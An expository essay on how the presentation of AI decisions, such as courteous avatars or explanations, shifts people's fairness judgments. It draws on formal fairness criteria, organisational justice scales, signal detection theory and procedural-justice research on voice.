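# How the presentation of AI decisions affects human judgments of their fairness

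## Actual fairness, perceived fairness and how each is measured

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to screen job applicants, set credit limits and pick out benefit claims for investigation. Whether such a system is fair depends partly on whom it approves, whom it refuses, and how often it errs about one group compared with another. *Formal fairness* refers to measurable properties that computer scientists have defined from these decisions and errors, such as equal approval rates for women and men. *Perceived fairness* is a person's judgment that a decision, or the way an organisation reached it, was fair. Researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, a conceptual paper without data of its own, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that a system may meet its designers' formal criteria and still seem unjust to the people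 it affects.

A company whose screening model rejects an applicant for an office job could deliver the news through different interfaces. One shows a single line of text on a web page. In another, a video avatar greets the applicant by name, delivers the same refusal and mentions that work experience counted most. The model, the data and the verdict are identical, but the *presentation* differs. Presentation is everything about how a decision reaches people that can change while the decision and the process behind it stay the same. Hearing a decision once can affect how someone judges it the second time, so experimenters usually assign people at random to one interface or the other and compare their fairness ratings. A difference in ratings that comes from the interface alone is a *presentation effect*.

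The applicant may feel better treated by the avatar, with some reason, since courtesy is part of treatment. The remark about work experience may make the refusal easier to understand. The applicant may also become more confident that the company held everyone to the same standard, but neither interface offers any evidence of this. The evidence is in the decisions about other applicants, which this applicant never sees.

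### Two formal criteria and the conflict between them

*Demographic parity* requires a system to approve the same share of each group. *Error-rate parity*, which computer scientists also call equalized odds, requires it to make mistakes at the same rate in each group. In lending, that means approving the same share of the people in each group who would repay, and the same share of the people in each group who would not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, which covers only the people who would repay.

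Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 60 people in group A would repay but only 30 in group B would. Suppose the lender's model ranks everyone who would repay above everyone who would default. If the lender approves 45 people in each group, 15 applicants in group A who would repay are denied loans, while in group B everyone who would repay gets a loan and so do 15 people who will default. If the lender instead approves only the people who would repay, it makes no errors in either group, but group A gets twice as many loans.

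| Policy | Approved (A / B) | Repayers approved (A / B) | Non-repayers approved (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 loans per group, repayers first | 45% / 45% | 75% / 100% | 0% / 21% |
| Loans to exactly the repayers | 60% / 30% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| 45 loans per group, by lot | 45% / 45% | 45% / 45% on average | 45% / 45% on average |

The lottery in the last row meets both criteria, and it does so by ignoring who will repay. A better model would not offer a way out. Write *p* for the share of a group that would repay, *T* for the share of repayers whom the lender approves and *F* for the share of non-repayers whom it approves. The group's approval rate is then *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*. If *T* and *F* are the same in both groups, as error-rate parity demands, the gap between the two approval rates comes to

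(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) × (*T* − *F*).

The gap vanishes only when the groups repay at the same rate or when *T* equals *F*, meaning the model approves good and bad applicants at the same rate. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove this in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, includes the same result. In Bargh and colleagues' example of an invented mortgage lender, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time. One setting of the lender's model satisfies every criterion, and with that setting the model approves 30% both of the people who repay and of those who don't.

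So a lender with a useful model and unequal groups has to choose. Hardt and colleagues argue against demographic parity because a lender can satisfy it by picking qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ, as the second row of the table shows. Error-rate parity is hard to check in practice because it requires knowing who would have repaid, and a lender never learns that about the people it refused. Bargh and colleagues note that Dutch bodies often rely on comparisons of the demographic-parity type because they lack such data. In hiring, even the "true outcome" in the data may be only an earlier manager's opinion of who was a good candidate. If that manager discriminated, a model can match those opinions equally well in both groups and still repeat the discrimination.

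Arithmetic does not settle which criterion is right, so a claim that a system is "actually" fair is incomplete without a stated criterion. Once the criterion is stated, whether the system meets it does not depend on anyone's impression of the system. Hardt and colleagues call criteria like these *oblivious*, meaning that computing them requires only the decisions, the true outcomes and the group memberships. (Demographic parity does not even require the true outcomes.) If the company in the example replaced its web page with the avatar for every applicant, neither measure would change as long as the same people applied and received the same decisions.

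### Four kinds of justice

Psychologists who study workplaces ask what leads people to call a decision just. *Justice rules* are the standards people use to judge fairness, and these psychologists sort them into four dimensions.

*Distributive justice* is fairness of the outcome. The usual rule is equity, an outcome in proportion to what the person contributed, but Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, defines distributive justice more broadly, as the degree to which a decision follows the allocation norm that suits the context. Equality may suit better where the aim is group harmony, and need where the aim is personal welfare. *Procedural justice* is fairness of the process, which includes consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias, and "voice", a chance to put one's case, which experimenters have studied since the 1970s. *Informational justice* concerns the reasons people get and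 whether those reasons are truthful. *Interpersonal justice* concerns how respectfully the decision-maker treats them. Some researchers combine the last two into one "interactional" dimension. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) does this, and also lists several applications of the theory to hiring software.

The standard instrument is a 20-item questionnaire that the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt published in 2001. Respondents rate each item from 1 ("to a very small extent") to 5 ("to a very large extent"). The table paraphrases two items for each dimension.

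| Dimension | Rules behind it | Typical items |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Equity | Does the outcome reflect the effort you put in? Is it justified by your performance? |
| Procedural | Consistency, accuracy, absence of bias, voice | Could you express your views? Was the procedure free of bias? |
| Informational | Truthfulness, justification | Did the decision-maker explain the procedure thoroughly? Was the explanation reasonable? |
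| Interpersonal | Respect, propriety | Did the decision-maker treat you politely? With dignity? |

For the rejected applicant, the formal criteria overlap with only part of this table. Lindermayr and colleagues liken distributive justice to demographic parity because both concern who gets what. They find formal metrics weakest on respect, explanation and the right to contest a decision. These are also the things a designer can most easily change by redesigning a screen.

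### What a rating can record

A scale like Colquitt's measures how far respondents think the decision-maker followed each rule. Applicants are the best judges of some items, such as whether the message felt respectful or whether there was a box in which to type a reply. But an applicant who has seen only the decision on their own application has to infer the answer to the item about bias, perhaps from the tone of the message or from a general opinion of computers. That answer is recorded as a number from 1 to 5, just like the answer about politeness, even though it is closer to a guess than to a report of experience.

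The scale's items also cover only how far someone followed the rules, not how far someone broke them, as Colquitt, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *Adding the "In" to Justice*. An applicant who got a curt message and one who got an insult might both tick "to a very small extent" for politeness. To find out whether this matters, the researchers interviewed 50 executive business students twice, a month apart, once about just treatment by a supervisor and once about unjust treatment. The interviews about unjust treatment produced 65 "it depends" answers, in which people weighed the situation or the supervisor's intent, compared with 13 in the interviews about just treatment. In a follow-up field study, a measure that included rule-breaking explained more of the variation in employees' reactions than the usual one-sided measures did. Studies of AI that borrow only the positive items may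 therefore miss part of how a bad interface affects people.

Colquitt and Rodell (2015), in *Measuring Justice and Fairness*, distinguish descriptive measures, which capture whether people think someone followed particular rules, from evaluative ones, which capture whether people think the result was fair overall. An applicant can agree that the company treated everyone consistently and still think the procedure as a whole unfair, for instance because they believe no software should make such a choice. *Justice at the millennium* (2001), a meta-analysis of 183 studies, found that the separate dimensions of justice were moderately to highly correlated, but that each still helped to explain perceived fairness. The high correlations make ratings of any single dimension hard to interpret. If the avatar raises scores for both respect and absence of bias, the applicant may have inferred one from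 the other, or may have given similar answers to similar questions because they were in a good mood.

*A Critical Analysis of the Conceptualization and Measurement of Organizational Justice* also criticizes the standard measures for relying on observations older than the twenty-first-century workplace. Colquitt's items on explanation and respect refer to the person who carried out the procedure. When software delivers a rejection, the respondent has to decide whether to rate the program, the avatar, the recruiter who bought the program, or the company. Two people with the same experience may choose differently.

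Many AI studies don't use the full scale. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review by Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), lists the measures used in the experiments it covers, which vary widely. A 2018 American study of managerial decisions, with 321 participants, used a single seven-point item. A British study from the same year, with 409 participants, used a short set of items on several dimensions. A single item is quick and gives an overall verdict, but when the score changes, the researcher cannot tell whether people's views changed about the outcome, the process or the interpersonal treatment. Two studies can therefore both report a rise in "fairness" when they have measured different things.

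### Correct, fair, and felt to be fair

Studies of AI decisions often conflate whether a decision was correct (matched the facts it was supposed to track), whether it was fair by a stated standard, and whether the decision subject (the person about whom the system decided) felt fairly treated. In the loan example, under equal approvals, the lender satisfied demographic parity but wrongly refused 15 applicants in group A who would have repaid. It also wrongly approved 15 applicants in group B who would later default, and they probably had no complaint. *Outcome favourability*, whether the decision went the subject's way, is distinct from all three, though it easily affects whether the subject feels fairly treated.

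Measured and perceived fairness diverged in the case of the Apple Card. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the new card, which Goldman Sachs underwrote, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar gaps, and a public argument about sexist algorithms followed. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, the New York State Department of Financial Services (2021) ran regressions on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, deliberate or otherwise. For every person who had complained to the regulator, the bank could name the factors behind the decision, such as income, debts or missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had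 different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

The bank had told its customers much less. A customer service agent could not explain the entrepreneur's result, and American law required lenders to give reasons for denying credit, but not for setting a low limit. Customers who objected had to wait six months before they could appeal. The Department concluded that a quicker review policy would have given consumers "a greater sense of fair treatment". Of the four dimensions, the complaints were initially about distributive justice, but the faults the Department confirmed were informational and procedural.

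The regulator's finding is narrower than a finding that the card was fair. It rests on a comparison of women and men with equivalent credit characteristics, which measures neither demographic parity nor error-rate parity. The comparison takes credit histories as given, and the Department observed that women in the United States still generally qualify for less credit, at higher cost, than white men. Someone who regards equal limits as the proper standard could look at the same regressions and disagree with the conclusion. The comparison also does not establish that the limits were correct, since a bank can treat women and men alike while setting everyone's limit too low. Only the borrowers' later repayments could show whether the limits were correct.

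The complainants had no access to the data, but they might still have disagreed if they had. In *Utility on the Brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) gave 109 people in a Zurich laboratory the complete results of an imaginary employment agency that allocated job coaching to white and Black job seekers. Participants chose the measure they thought most appropriate, calculated it for both groups and then rated the fairness of the allocation. The 25 who chose overall accuracy, which differed little between the groups (77% against 72%), gave an average rating of 4.2. The 14 who chose the share of each group that got coaching and then found a job, which differed more (69% against 46%), gave an average of 2.5. The paper says the scale runs to 7 in one place and to 5 in another, but it also reports an average of 5.27, which is possible only if the scale runs to 7. Because participants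 chose their own measure, the difference in ratings may partly reflect who chose which one, though they were all rating the same allocation.

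## When a presentation effect counts as a distortion

If the rejected applicant rates the avatar's refusal as fairer than the web page's, that is a presentation effect, but the company has not necessarily misled anyone. The extra courtesy was real, and the remark about work experience may have been informative. A presentation effect becomes a *distortion* when it changes someone's answer to a question on which the presentation offers no evidence. An applicant who concludes from the avatar's friendly manner that the company treats women and men alike has made this mistake, even if the conclusion is true.

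### Two tests

A researcher can change how a decision is presented, without changing the decision itself, and see whether people judge its fairness differently. This *presentation test* is the randomized comparison of interfaces from the previous section. The researcher can also run a *decision test*, which changes the decision but not the presentation. For example, every participant sees the same plain web page, but some see results from a model that scores women and men by the same rule, while others see results from one that marks women down. If both groups give the same fairness ratings, the ratings carry no information about the discrimination.

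A study that runs only the presentation test cannot show that people judge badly. If the average fairness rating is 3.1 with the web page and 3.8 with the avatar, the ratings do not show which is closer to the truth. The avatar may have reduced an unwarranted suspicion of a fair decision or a justified suspicion of an unfair one. A study with only one decision also cannot show whether participants would have told a fair decision from an unfair one with either interface. A null result is just as ambiguous, because people whose ratings do not change with the interface may be paying close attention to the decision or may have already made up their minds about hiring software.

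The decision test can also miss distortions. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants gave an algorithm lower ratings when they learned that it was biased against particular groups. Their judgments therefore followed the facts, although a favourable result for themselves had a larger effect. But people who respond to a bias when a researcher describes it in plain words might still overlook it in another format. To find out whether a presentation distorts judgment, a researcher has to combine the tests by showing both fair and unfair decisions through every interface. The researcher can then check whether the gap between the ratings of fair and unfair decisions widens or narrows from one interface to the next.

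Researchers have not often done this. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, found that studies of fairness relied mainly on participants' ratings. Only a few used an objective measure, such as whether people followed a model's unfair recommendations. One reason may be that many designers want to raise ratings. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes explanations as a key mechanism for "enhancing perceived fairness", but this is a sensible aim only when the system is fair. Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, ask how well explanations enable people to assess whether an automated system is fair. By that standard, a good explanation of an unfair system should lower its fairness ratings.

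### Sensitivity and response bias

Once a study includes both fair and unfair decisions, the researcher can analyse it with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists first used to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone. The theory assumes that each decision gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of unfairness, and that the judge flags the decision as unfair if the impression exceeds some threshold. Impressions vary, so some fair decisions look worse than some unfair ones. A judge with a low threshold will catch most of the unfair decisions but will also flag many fair ones. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more unfair decisions through. To reduce both errors at once, the judge needs impressions that separate fair decisions from unfair ones more clearly.

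The *hit rate* is the share of unfair decisions that the judge flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of fair decisions that the judge flags. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the usual formulas:

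*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

*Sensitivity* (*d′*) is how well the judge tells unfair decisions from fair ones. It equals the distance, in standard deviations, between the judge's average impressions of fair and unfair decisions, so a value of 0 means the judge cannot tell them apart. *Response bias* (*c*) is how readily the judge calls any decision unfair, whatever the facts. It is positive when the judge is reluctant to call decisions unfair and negative when the judge does so readily.

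Suppose reviewers look at 100 unfair and 100 fair hiring decisions through each of three interfaces. Interface A is plain text. Interface B has the same content in warmer wording. Interface C shows each applicant's record beside the records and outcomes of similar applicants.

| Interface | Unfair decisions flagged | Fair decisions flagged | Total flags | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain text | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 90 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
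| B: warmer wording | 40 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 55 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| C: similar applicants shown | 75 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 90 | 1.71 | 0.18 |

For interface A, *z*(60%) is 0.253 and *z*(30%) is −0.524. Their difference, *d′*, is 0.78, and half their sum with the sign reversed, *c*, is 0.14.

A company that counted complaints would choose interface B, which cuts them from 90 to 55. But reviewers using B are no better at telling unfair decisions from fair ones, and 60 unfair decisions now go unflagged instead of 40. Interface C draws as many complaints as A, so the company would see no improvement, although 75 of C's 90 complaints are justified, compared with 60 of A's 90. The percentage of correct answers would also mislead the company, because it drops from 65% with A to 62.5% with B, as if the warmer wording had made reviewers slightly worse at the task. Sensitivity is a better measure. The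 theory implies that reviewers asked to pick the unfair decision from a pair, one fair and one unfair, would be right about 71% of the time with A or B and about 89% of the time with C.

A change in response bias is not always a distortion. The right threshold depends on how common unfair decisions are and how harmful each kind of error is. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Courts give those instructions to influence how willing jurors are to convict. If interface B truthfully warned reviewers that each false complaint would delay someone's job offer by a month, they would be right to flag fewer decisions. Warm wording doesn't change how common unfair decisions are or how harmful the errors are, so it gives reviewers no reason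 to flag fewer.

Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, report what they believe is the first signal detection analysis of real judgments about discrimination. Earlier researchers had borrowed the theory's vocabulary, but they often showed participants a single scenario and rarely included fair cases. In their first study, 247 people learned online how a company awarded pay raises. An employee deserved a raise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5, and participants practised until they had predicted 18 of 20 consecutive decisions correctly. Each then reviewed 256 decisions by a panel of human supervisors, with the employee's scores, name and portrait on the screen, and flagged the ones that might be biased. Sensitivity was 1.66 and response bias was 0.15. By the formulas above, a typical participant flagged about 75% of the unjust decisions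 and 16% of the just ones, which is close to interface C. However, the participants had been trained in the standard and could see the relevant scores, advantages that a rejected applicant usually lacks.

The participants flagged denied raises more readily than granted ones, whether or not the employee deserved a raise. Their threshold was about half a standard deviation lower for denials. If the study had included only unjust decisions, the researchers might have concluded that people are much better at recognizing injustice when it hurts someone. Across the first three studies combined, sensitivity was higher for denials, but only by about 0.04. The shift in threshold disappeared when the panel in the story instead assigned trainees to two equally respected departments, so that neither assignment did more harm than the other. The lower threshold for denials is hard to call a mistake, since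 overlooking an unjust denial arguably does more harm than overlooking an undeserved raise.

Response bias also covers two psychological processes that a designer might want to distinguish. With interface B, all the decisions may have looked slightly fairer, or they may have looked as bad as before while the reviewers felt less inclined to complain. As Jakob and colleagues note, signal detection theory treats a uniform shift in perceived evidence as response bias, so *c* would be the same in either case. The formula for *d′* also assumes that impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread for fair and unfair decisions. Where this is wrong, a change of threshold can look like a change in sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that ratings can test this assumption, but yes-or-no answers cannot. A five-point scale has four possible cut-offs, each with its own hit rate and false-alarm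 rate. These four pairs trace a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity without assuming equal spreads. Researchers could therefore keep their existing fairness scales, as long as they showed participants both fair and unfair decisions.

Interface C is invented, but real displays can change how well people catch an AI system's errors. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the design of the display affected their performance. The system's errors were factual, so the researchers could score each answer against the correct one.

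To measure how well people detect unfairness, someone first has to sort the decisions into fair and unfair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for studying the people who check AI systems' outputs, and they stress that the researcher must choose a standard of unfairness before measuring anything. Jakob and colleagues could use their rule about pay raises as the standard. The formal criteria in the previous section don't label single decisions. Demographic parity is a property of a set of decisions, so no individual refusal violates it. To find out whether people can spot a violation, a researcher would have to show them many sets of decisions, some with parity and some without, and treat each set as one case. A high *d′* is only as meaningful as the standard used to calculate it. Narayanan (2025),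 in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. If so, a person could be excellent at spotting departures from parity and still miss the harm that matters most.

### Why surface features might sway a judgment

Two psychological theories that predate current research on AI offer an explanation. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model* distinguishes two routes to a judgment. People on the *central route* think through the content, while those on the *peripheral route* rely on superficial cues and simple rules, such as trusting a message because an expert delivered it. Which route someone takes depends on their motivation, their mental capacity and how much the matter affects them.

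*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) reports an experiment that varied both the content of an advertisement and its presentation. Undergraduates read a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments for a product, endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The quality of the arguments affected the students' attitudes more when they felt involved with the product, and the endorser affected them more when they did not. Because the experiment paired each set of arguments with each type of endorser, it served as both a decision test and a presentation test. The researchers could see that involvement made people more responsive to the arguments as well as less responsive to the celebrities.

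According to *fairness heuristic theory*, developed by Allan Lind, Kees van den Bos and others, people often have to decide how to respond to an authority before they know whether it is fair, so they use the kind of fairness they can observe as a substitute for the kind they can't. *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know the outcome of others?* (van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, 1997) applies this idea to outcomes. People who do not know what others received have little basis for judging their own share, and may judge it by how fair the procedure seemed. In three further experiments, reported in *Uncertainty management*, some participants first answered two questions about feeling uncertain. The fairness of a procedure had a stronger effect on how these participants felt about their treatment than on how the others felt. The experiments measured feelings about treatment, so they do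 not show that uncertain people become worse at recognizing an unfair decision.

The theories suggest different remedies for the rejected applicant. According to the elaboration likelihood model, an applicant who cares a great deal about the job should be more likely to take the central route and think carefully about the decision. But the company has provided almost no information to think about. Fairness heuristic theory fits this situation better, because the applicant can't see how the company treated the other candidates and so judges fairness by their own treatment. More time or motivation would not help much, but data on the other candidates might.

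Relying on courtesy to judge fairness can also be reasonable. If companies that write considerate rejections also tend to check their models for bias, then a considerate rejection is weak evidence of a fair process. An experimenter who assigns the wording at random removes that link, so participants who rely on courtesy will look gullible in the laboratory even if doing so is sensible in everyday life. Courtesy would become weaker evidence outside the laboratory too if any company could buy a polite avatar cheaply, regardless of how fair its model was.

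Lindermayr and colleagues apply both theories to algorithms. In their framework, people process information about a system, including its interface and any explanations, by the central or the peripheral route. They use it to build a *mental model*, an internal picture of what the system contains and how it works, which they compare with their norms. Trust in the developer and other people's verdicts also influence their judgment, while time pressure, motivation and knowledge of AI affect how carefully they think. The framework implies that people judge their own picture of a system, which may be wrong. No evidence yet supports it as an account of AI decisions. Lindermayr and colleagues describe the project as in an "early theoretical phase", with experiments and surveys to follow, and they found little research on how people picture the fairness of AI systems.

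### Whether respect is part of fairness

In the example of interfaces A and B, warm wording looks like a trick because only the decisions are counted as fair or unfair. Many justice researchers would object, because they regard respectful treatment and honest reasons as dimensions of fairness in their own right, alongside outcome and process. On this view, a company that replaces a curt message with a courteous notice that gives reasons has become fairer, and an applicant who then rates it as fairer has noticed a real improvement. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc lists what organizations might expect from human involvement in automated decisions, and its list separates respecting people's dignity and giving reasons from correcting bias and error. A system could therefore make no errors and still wrong the people it decides about. Narayanan's argument gives this view some support, because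 if formal criteria are only loosely related to how people fare, they are a poor basis for calling people's impressions mistaken.

This view is right about ratings of treatment, and I would be wrong to exempt overall ratings from it.

When people are asked "How fair was this?", they can legitimately take courtesy into account, so an experimenter cannot call it an error if they give the more courteous interface a higher rating. But if they are asked a narrower question, such as whether the company held women and men to the same standard, the answer is the same with either interface, and kinder wording should not raise the rating.

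Lindermayr and colleagues go further and argue that a fair system must both pass formal checks and be judged fair by the people subject to its decisions. But interface B would bring a company closer to meeting the second condition while 60 unfair decisions went unnoticed. They partly guard against this by asking for "informed and well-calibrated" judgments, which would have to follow the facts. The decision test measures whether judgments do so.

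People can also be wrong about how they were treated. Informational justice requires truthfulness, so a courteous notice that gives a false reason violates it. An applicant who cannot check the reason will probably think the company was honest as well as courteous.

### Three difficult cases

Telling rejected applicants that work experience counted most is both a courtesy and a piece of information. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a study of how people perceive justice in algorithmic decisions, links explanations to informational justice and to people's ability to assess the process and the outcome. A researcher can separate the effect of the courtesy from that of the information by changing the reason while keeping the tone the same. Some notices could cite too little work experience, and others a career break that coincided with maternity leave. If both reasons raise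 fairness ratings equally, people are responding to the courtesy of being given a reason. If the work-experience reason raises the ratings and the maternity-leave reason lowers them, people are using the content.

A chart that makes a real gap easier to see can sharply lower fairness ratings even though the decisions stay the same. The presentation test would show a large effect, but the effect is not a distortion if the chart is accurate and the same kind of chart leaves ratings high for a system without a gap. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes this pattern for explanations, which lowered perceived fairness when they exposed uneven distributions and raised it when they showed equality. An accurate chart can still mislead by its choice of measure. In the earlier loan example, the lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would look unfair in a chart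 of approval rates, even to viewers who care only about errors, unless they knew that it had made none.

A rude but accurate notice can make a decision seem less fair than it is. Suppose the company writes, "You have two years' experience and we require five. Don't waste our time again." The applicant is right to rate the treatment as poor, and to give a lower overall rating than they would give a polite version. But if the rudeness also persuades the applicant that the company waived the five-year rule for others, it has distorted their judgment. Rude notices would probably make people more willing to complain, without helping anyone tell fair decisions from unfair ones. A regulator might welcome the extra reports of unfair decisions, but it would also have to investigate more complaints about fair ones.

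## How process, voice and outcome shape the sense of fairness

Research on fair procedure began with legal disputes. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker distinguished two kinds of control that people in a dispute can have. *Decision control* is power over the outcome, and *process control* is influence over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. People who bargain directly keep both. They give up some process control when they use a mediator, but they can still reject the result. They leave the decision to someone else in an idealized adversarial trial, but they present their own case. They have neither kind of control when an inquisitor both investigates and decides.

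Thibaut and Walker described several such procedures to American students, without using words like "judge" or "lawyer", and a strong majority chose the adversarial one as the fairest. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, reports that later studies found the same preference in European countries whose own courts are inquisitorial. Thibaut and Walker also found that the procedure people thought fairest, in which each side had its own representative, gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of facts than one in which a neutral third party assembled them.

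In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal published criteria for fair procedure that go beyond control. They include consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias, a chance to correct mistakes and respect for ethical standards. These five criteria and Thibaut and Walker's two kinds of control make up the seven procedural items in Colquitt's questionnaire.

### The fair process effect

People accept a decision more readily, even one that goes against them, if they think the process was fair, which researchers call the *fair process effect*. For example, federal courts in nine American states sent certain civil cases to an arbitrator, whose award the litigants could reject in favour of a trial. Among the litigants surveyed, this choice was more closely related to how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardized coefficient of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). Surveys like this cannot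 rule out that people who had already decided to accept the award then rated the procedure more favourably, but the effect also appears in experiments that assign the procedure at random.

New Jersey's experience with arbitration in the 1980s showed how much people want a hearing. The state introduced arbitration for car-accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to relieve its courts. Few of these cases had gone to trial before, because the parties usually settled privately. Once arbitration was available, private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, and the average case took longer. Litigants most often said they wanted to "tell my side of the story", and rated this as more important than winning.

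Thibaut and Walker's *instrumental* explanation is that people value having a say because it improves their chances of a favorable outcome. From the late 1980s, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a *relational* explanation, in which the way a group treats people shows them where they stand. A chance to speak is then a sign of respect, whether or not it changes the result. If people valued voice only for instrumental reasons, they would place no value on voice that obviously could not change anything.

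In one experiment, the fairness of a trial affected people's view of the verdict when the case was ambiguous. But when they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. Fairness heuristic theory would predict this, since people have less need to judge an outcome by its procedure when they can judge it directly.

### Speaking before the decision, after it or not at all

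Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published the classic test of the two explanations in 1990. They randomly assigned students to one of three conditions in a simulated job where the experimenter set their workload.

- **Voice before the decision.** The experimenter described a demanding schedule as tentative, invited the students' views, and then announced a final schedule closer to what they had suggested.
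- **Voice after the decision.** The experimenter announced the schedule, said that it was final, and invited comments anyway. After listening, he calmly repeated the original decision.
- **No voice.** The students had no chance to comment.

The students who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke afterwards gave lower ratings, but still significantly higher than those of students who never spoke. MacCoun calls the experiment perhaps the most direct and powerful analysis of whether procedures can mislead people.

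The higher ratings from students who spoke before the decision are hard to interpret, because those students had some influence and also got a schedule more to their liking. The students who spoke after the decision had neither advantage. The experimenter had said outright that nothing would change, and nothing did. Real influence over the workload therefore can't explain the difference between their ratings and those of the silent students, which is a serious problem for a purely instrumental account.

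The higher fairness ratings may have been reasonable, since asking for people's opinions is better treatment than ignoring them. But the students who spoke too late also reported more *control* than the silent ones. This was a distortion, because they had no more control and a polite hearing was no evidence that they did. Lind and his co-authors drew the same conclusion and added that the effect should be stronger outside the laboratory, where a decision-maker can hide that nobody will act on the comments.

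### The worry about hollow voice

If people feel fairly treated after a hearing that could not have helped them, an organisation can win their goodwill without changing its outcomes. Critics call the result *false consciousness*, a Marxist term for mistaken beliefs that help to keep the people who hold them at a disadvantage. Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, argues that research on procedure has itself encouraged such beliefs. Procedures that look fair often are not, and even a technically fair procedure may have a predetermined outcome. Majority voting, for instance, gives a permanent minority the appearance of taking part but no real share of control. Fox also objects to turning the finding that people care more about procedure than outcomes into advice that they should.

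MacCoun gives examples of officials and companies using the effect deliberately. A plaintiff's lawyer had agreed to a settlement but feared his client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement. An insurance executive asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

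These examples are more ambiguous than they look. The plaintiff may have cared more about being heard than about the money, as the New Jersey litigants did, and in that case the judge gave her something she wanted. It would be patronising to call her satisfaction false. But if she believed her testimony might still change the settlement, she was mistaken about a fact. MacCoun suggests looking for mistakes of this kind. Researchers can find them by comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does, without deciding which outcomes are just. The students' ratings of their control allow this comparison.

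In research by Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind, people who did not yet know the outcome preferred the procedure that seemed likely to serve them best. Once they knew the outcome, they judged the procedure by how they had been treated. This shift makes it hard to tell what people really want from a procedure. A critic could say that the later view is a rationalization of defeat. Tyler and his colleagues think the earlier view is mistaken, because people overestimate how self-interested they are until they have experienced a procedure.

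### Two replies: expectations and frustration

One reply is that letting people speak without letting them influence the decision may raise hopes that the organisation then has to disappoint. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, tested whether voice raises hopes. In their first experiment, 129 students listed unusual uses for a cardboard box, and the experimenters told them that the more creative half would win $5. Some students then wrote an explanation of why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenters told the others that they normally asked for this explanation but were skipping it, and had them write about their home town instead. Students who had made their case were more confident of winning. Arguing could not improve everyone's odds, because half of the entrants would win regardless.

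These students also rated the process as fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Their confidence that they would win did not explain the difference, since it was almost uncorrelated with their fairness ratings (0.035). A second experiment with 355 people, which also measured how respected participants felt, produced a similar difference of about 0.4 points. Feeling respected helped to explain the effect in the comparison with people whom the experimenter had openly denied a say, but not in the comparison with people who had never heard that a say was possible. The relational explanation therefore fits these results better than the instrumental one, but does not account for all of them.

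Hildreth and colleagues' results give little support to their inference that symbolic voice is a poor way to pacify people because it raises expectations that the outcome may not meet. The experimenters did not grade anyone's ideas and chose the winners at random, so participants' written explanations had no effect on who won. Yet the losers in the second experiment who had made their case were more positive about the experience than those who had not. Any disappointment was too small to cancel the benefit of having made their case. But the losers did not yet know that nobody had graded their work, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people find out.

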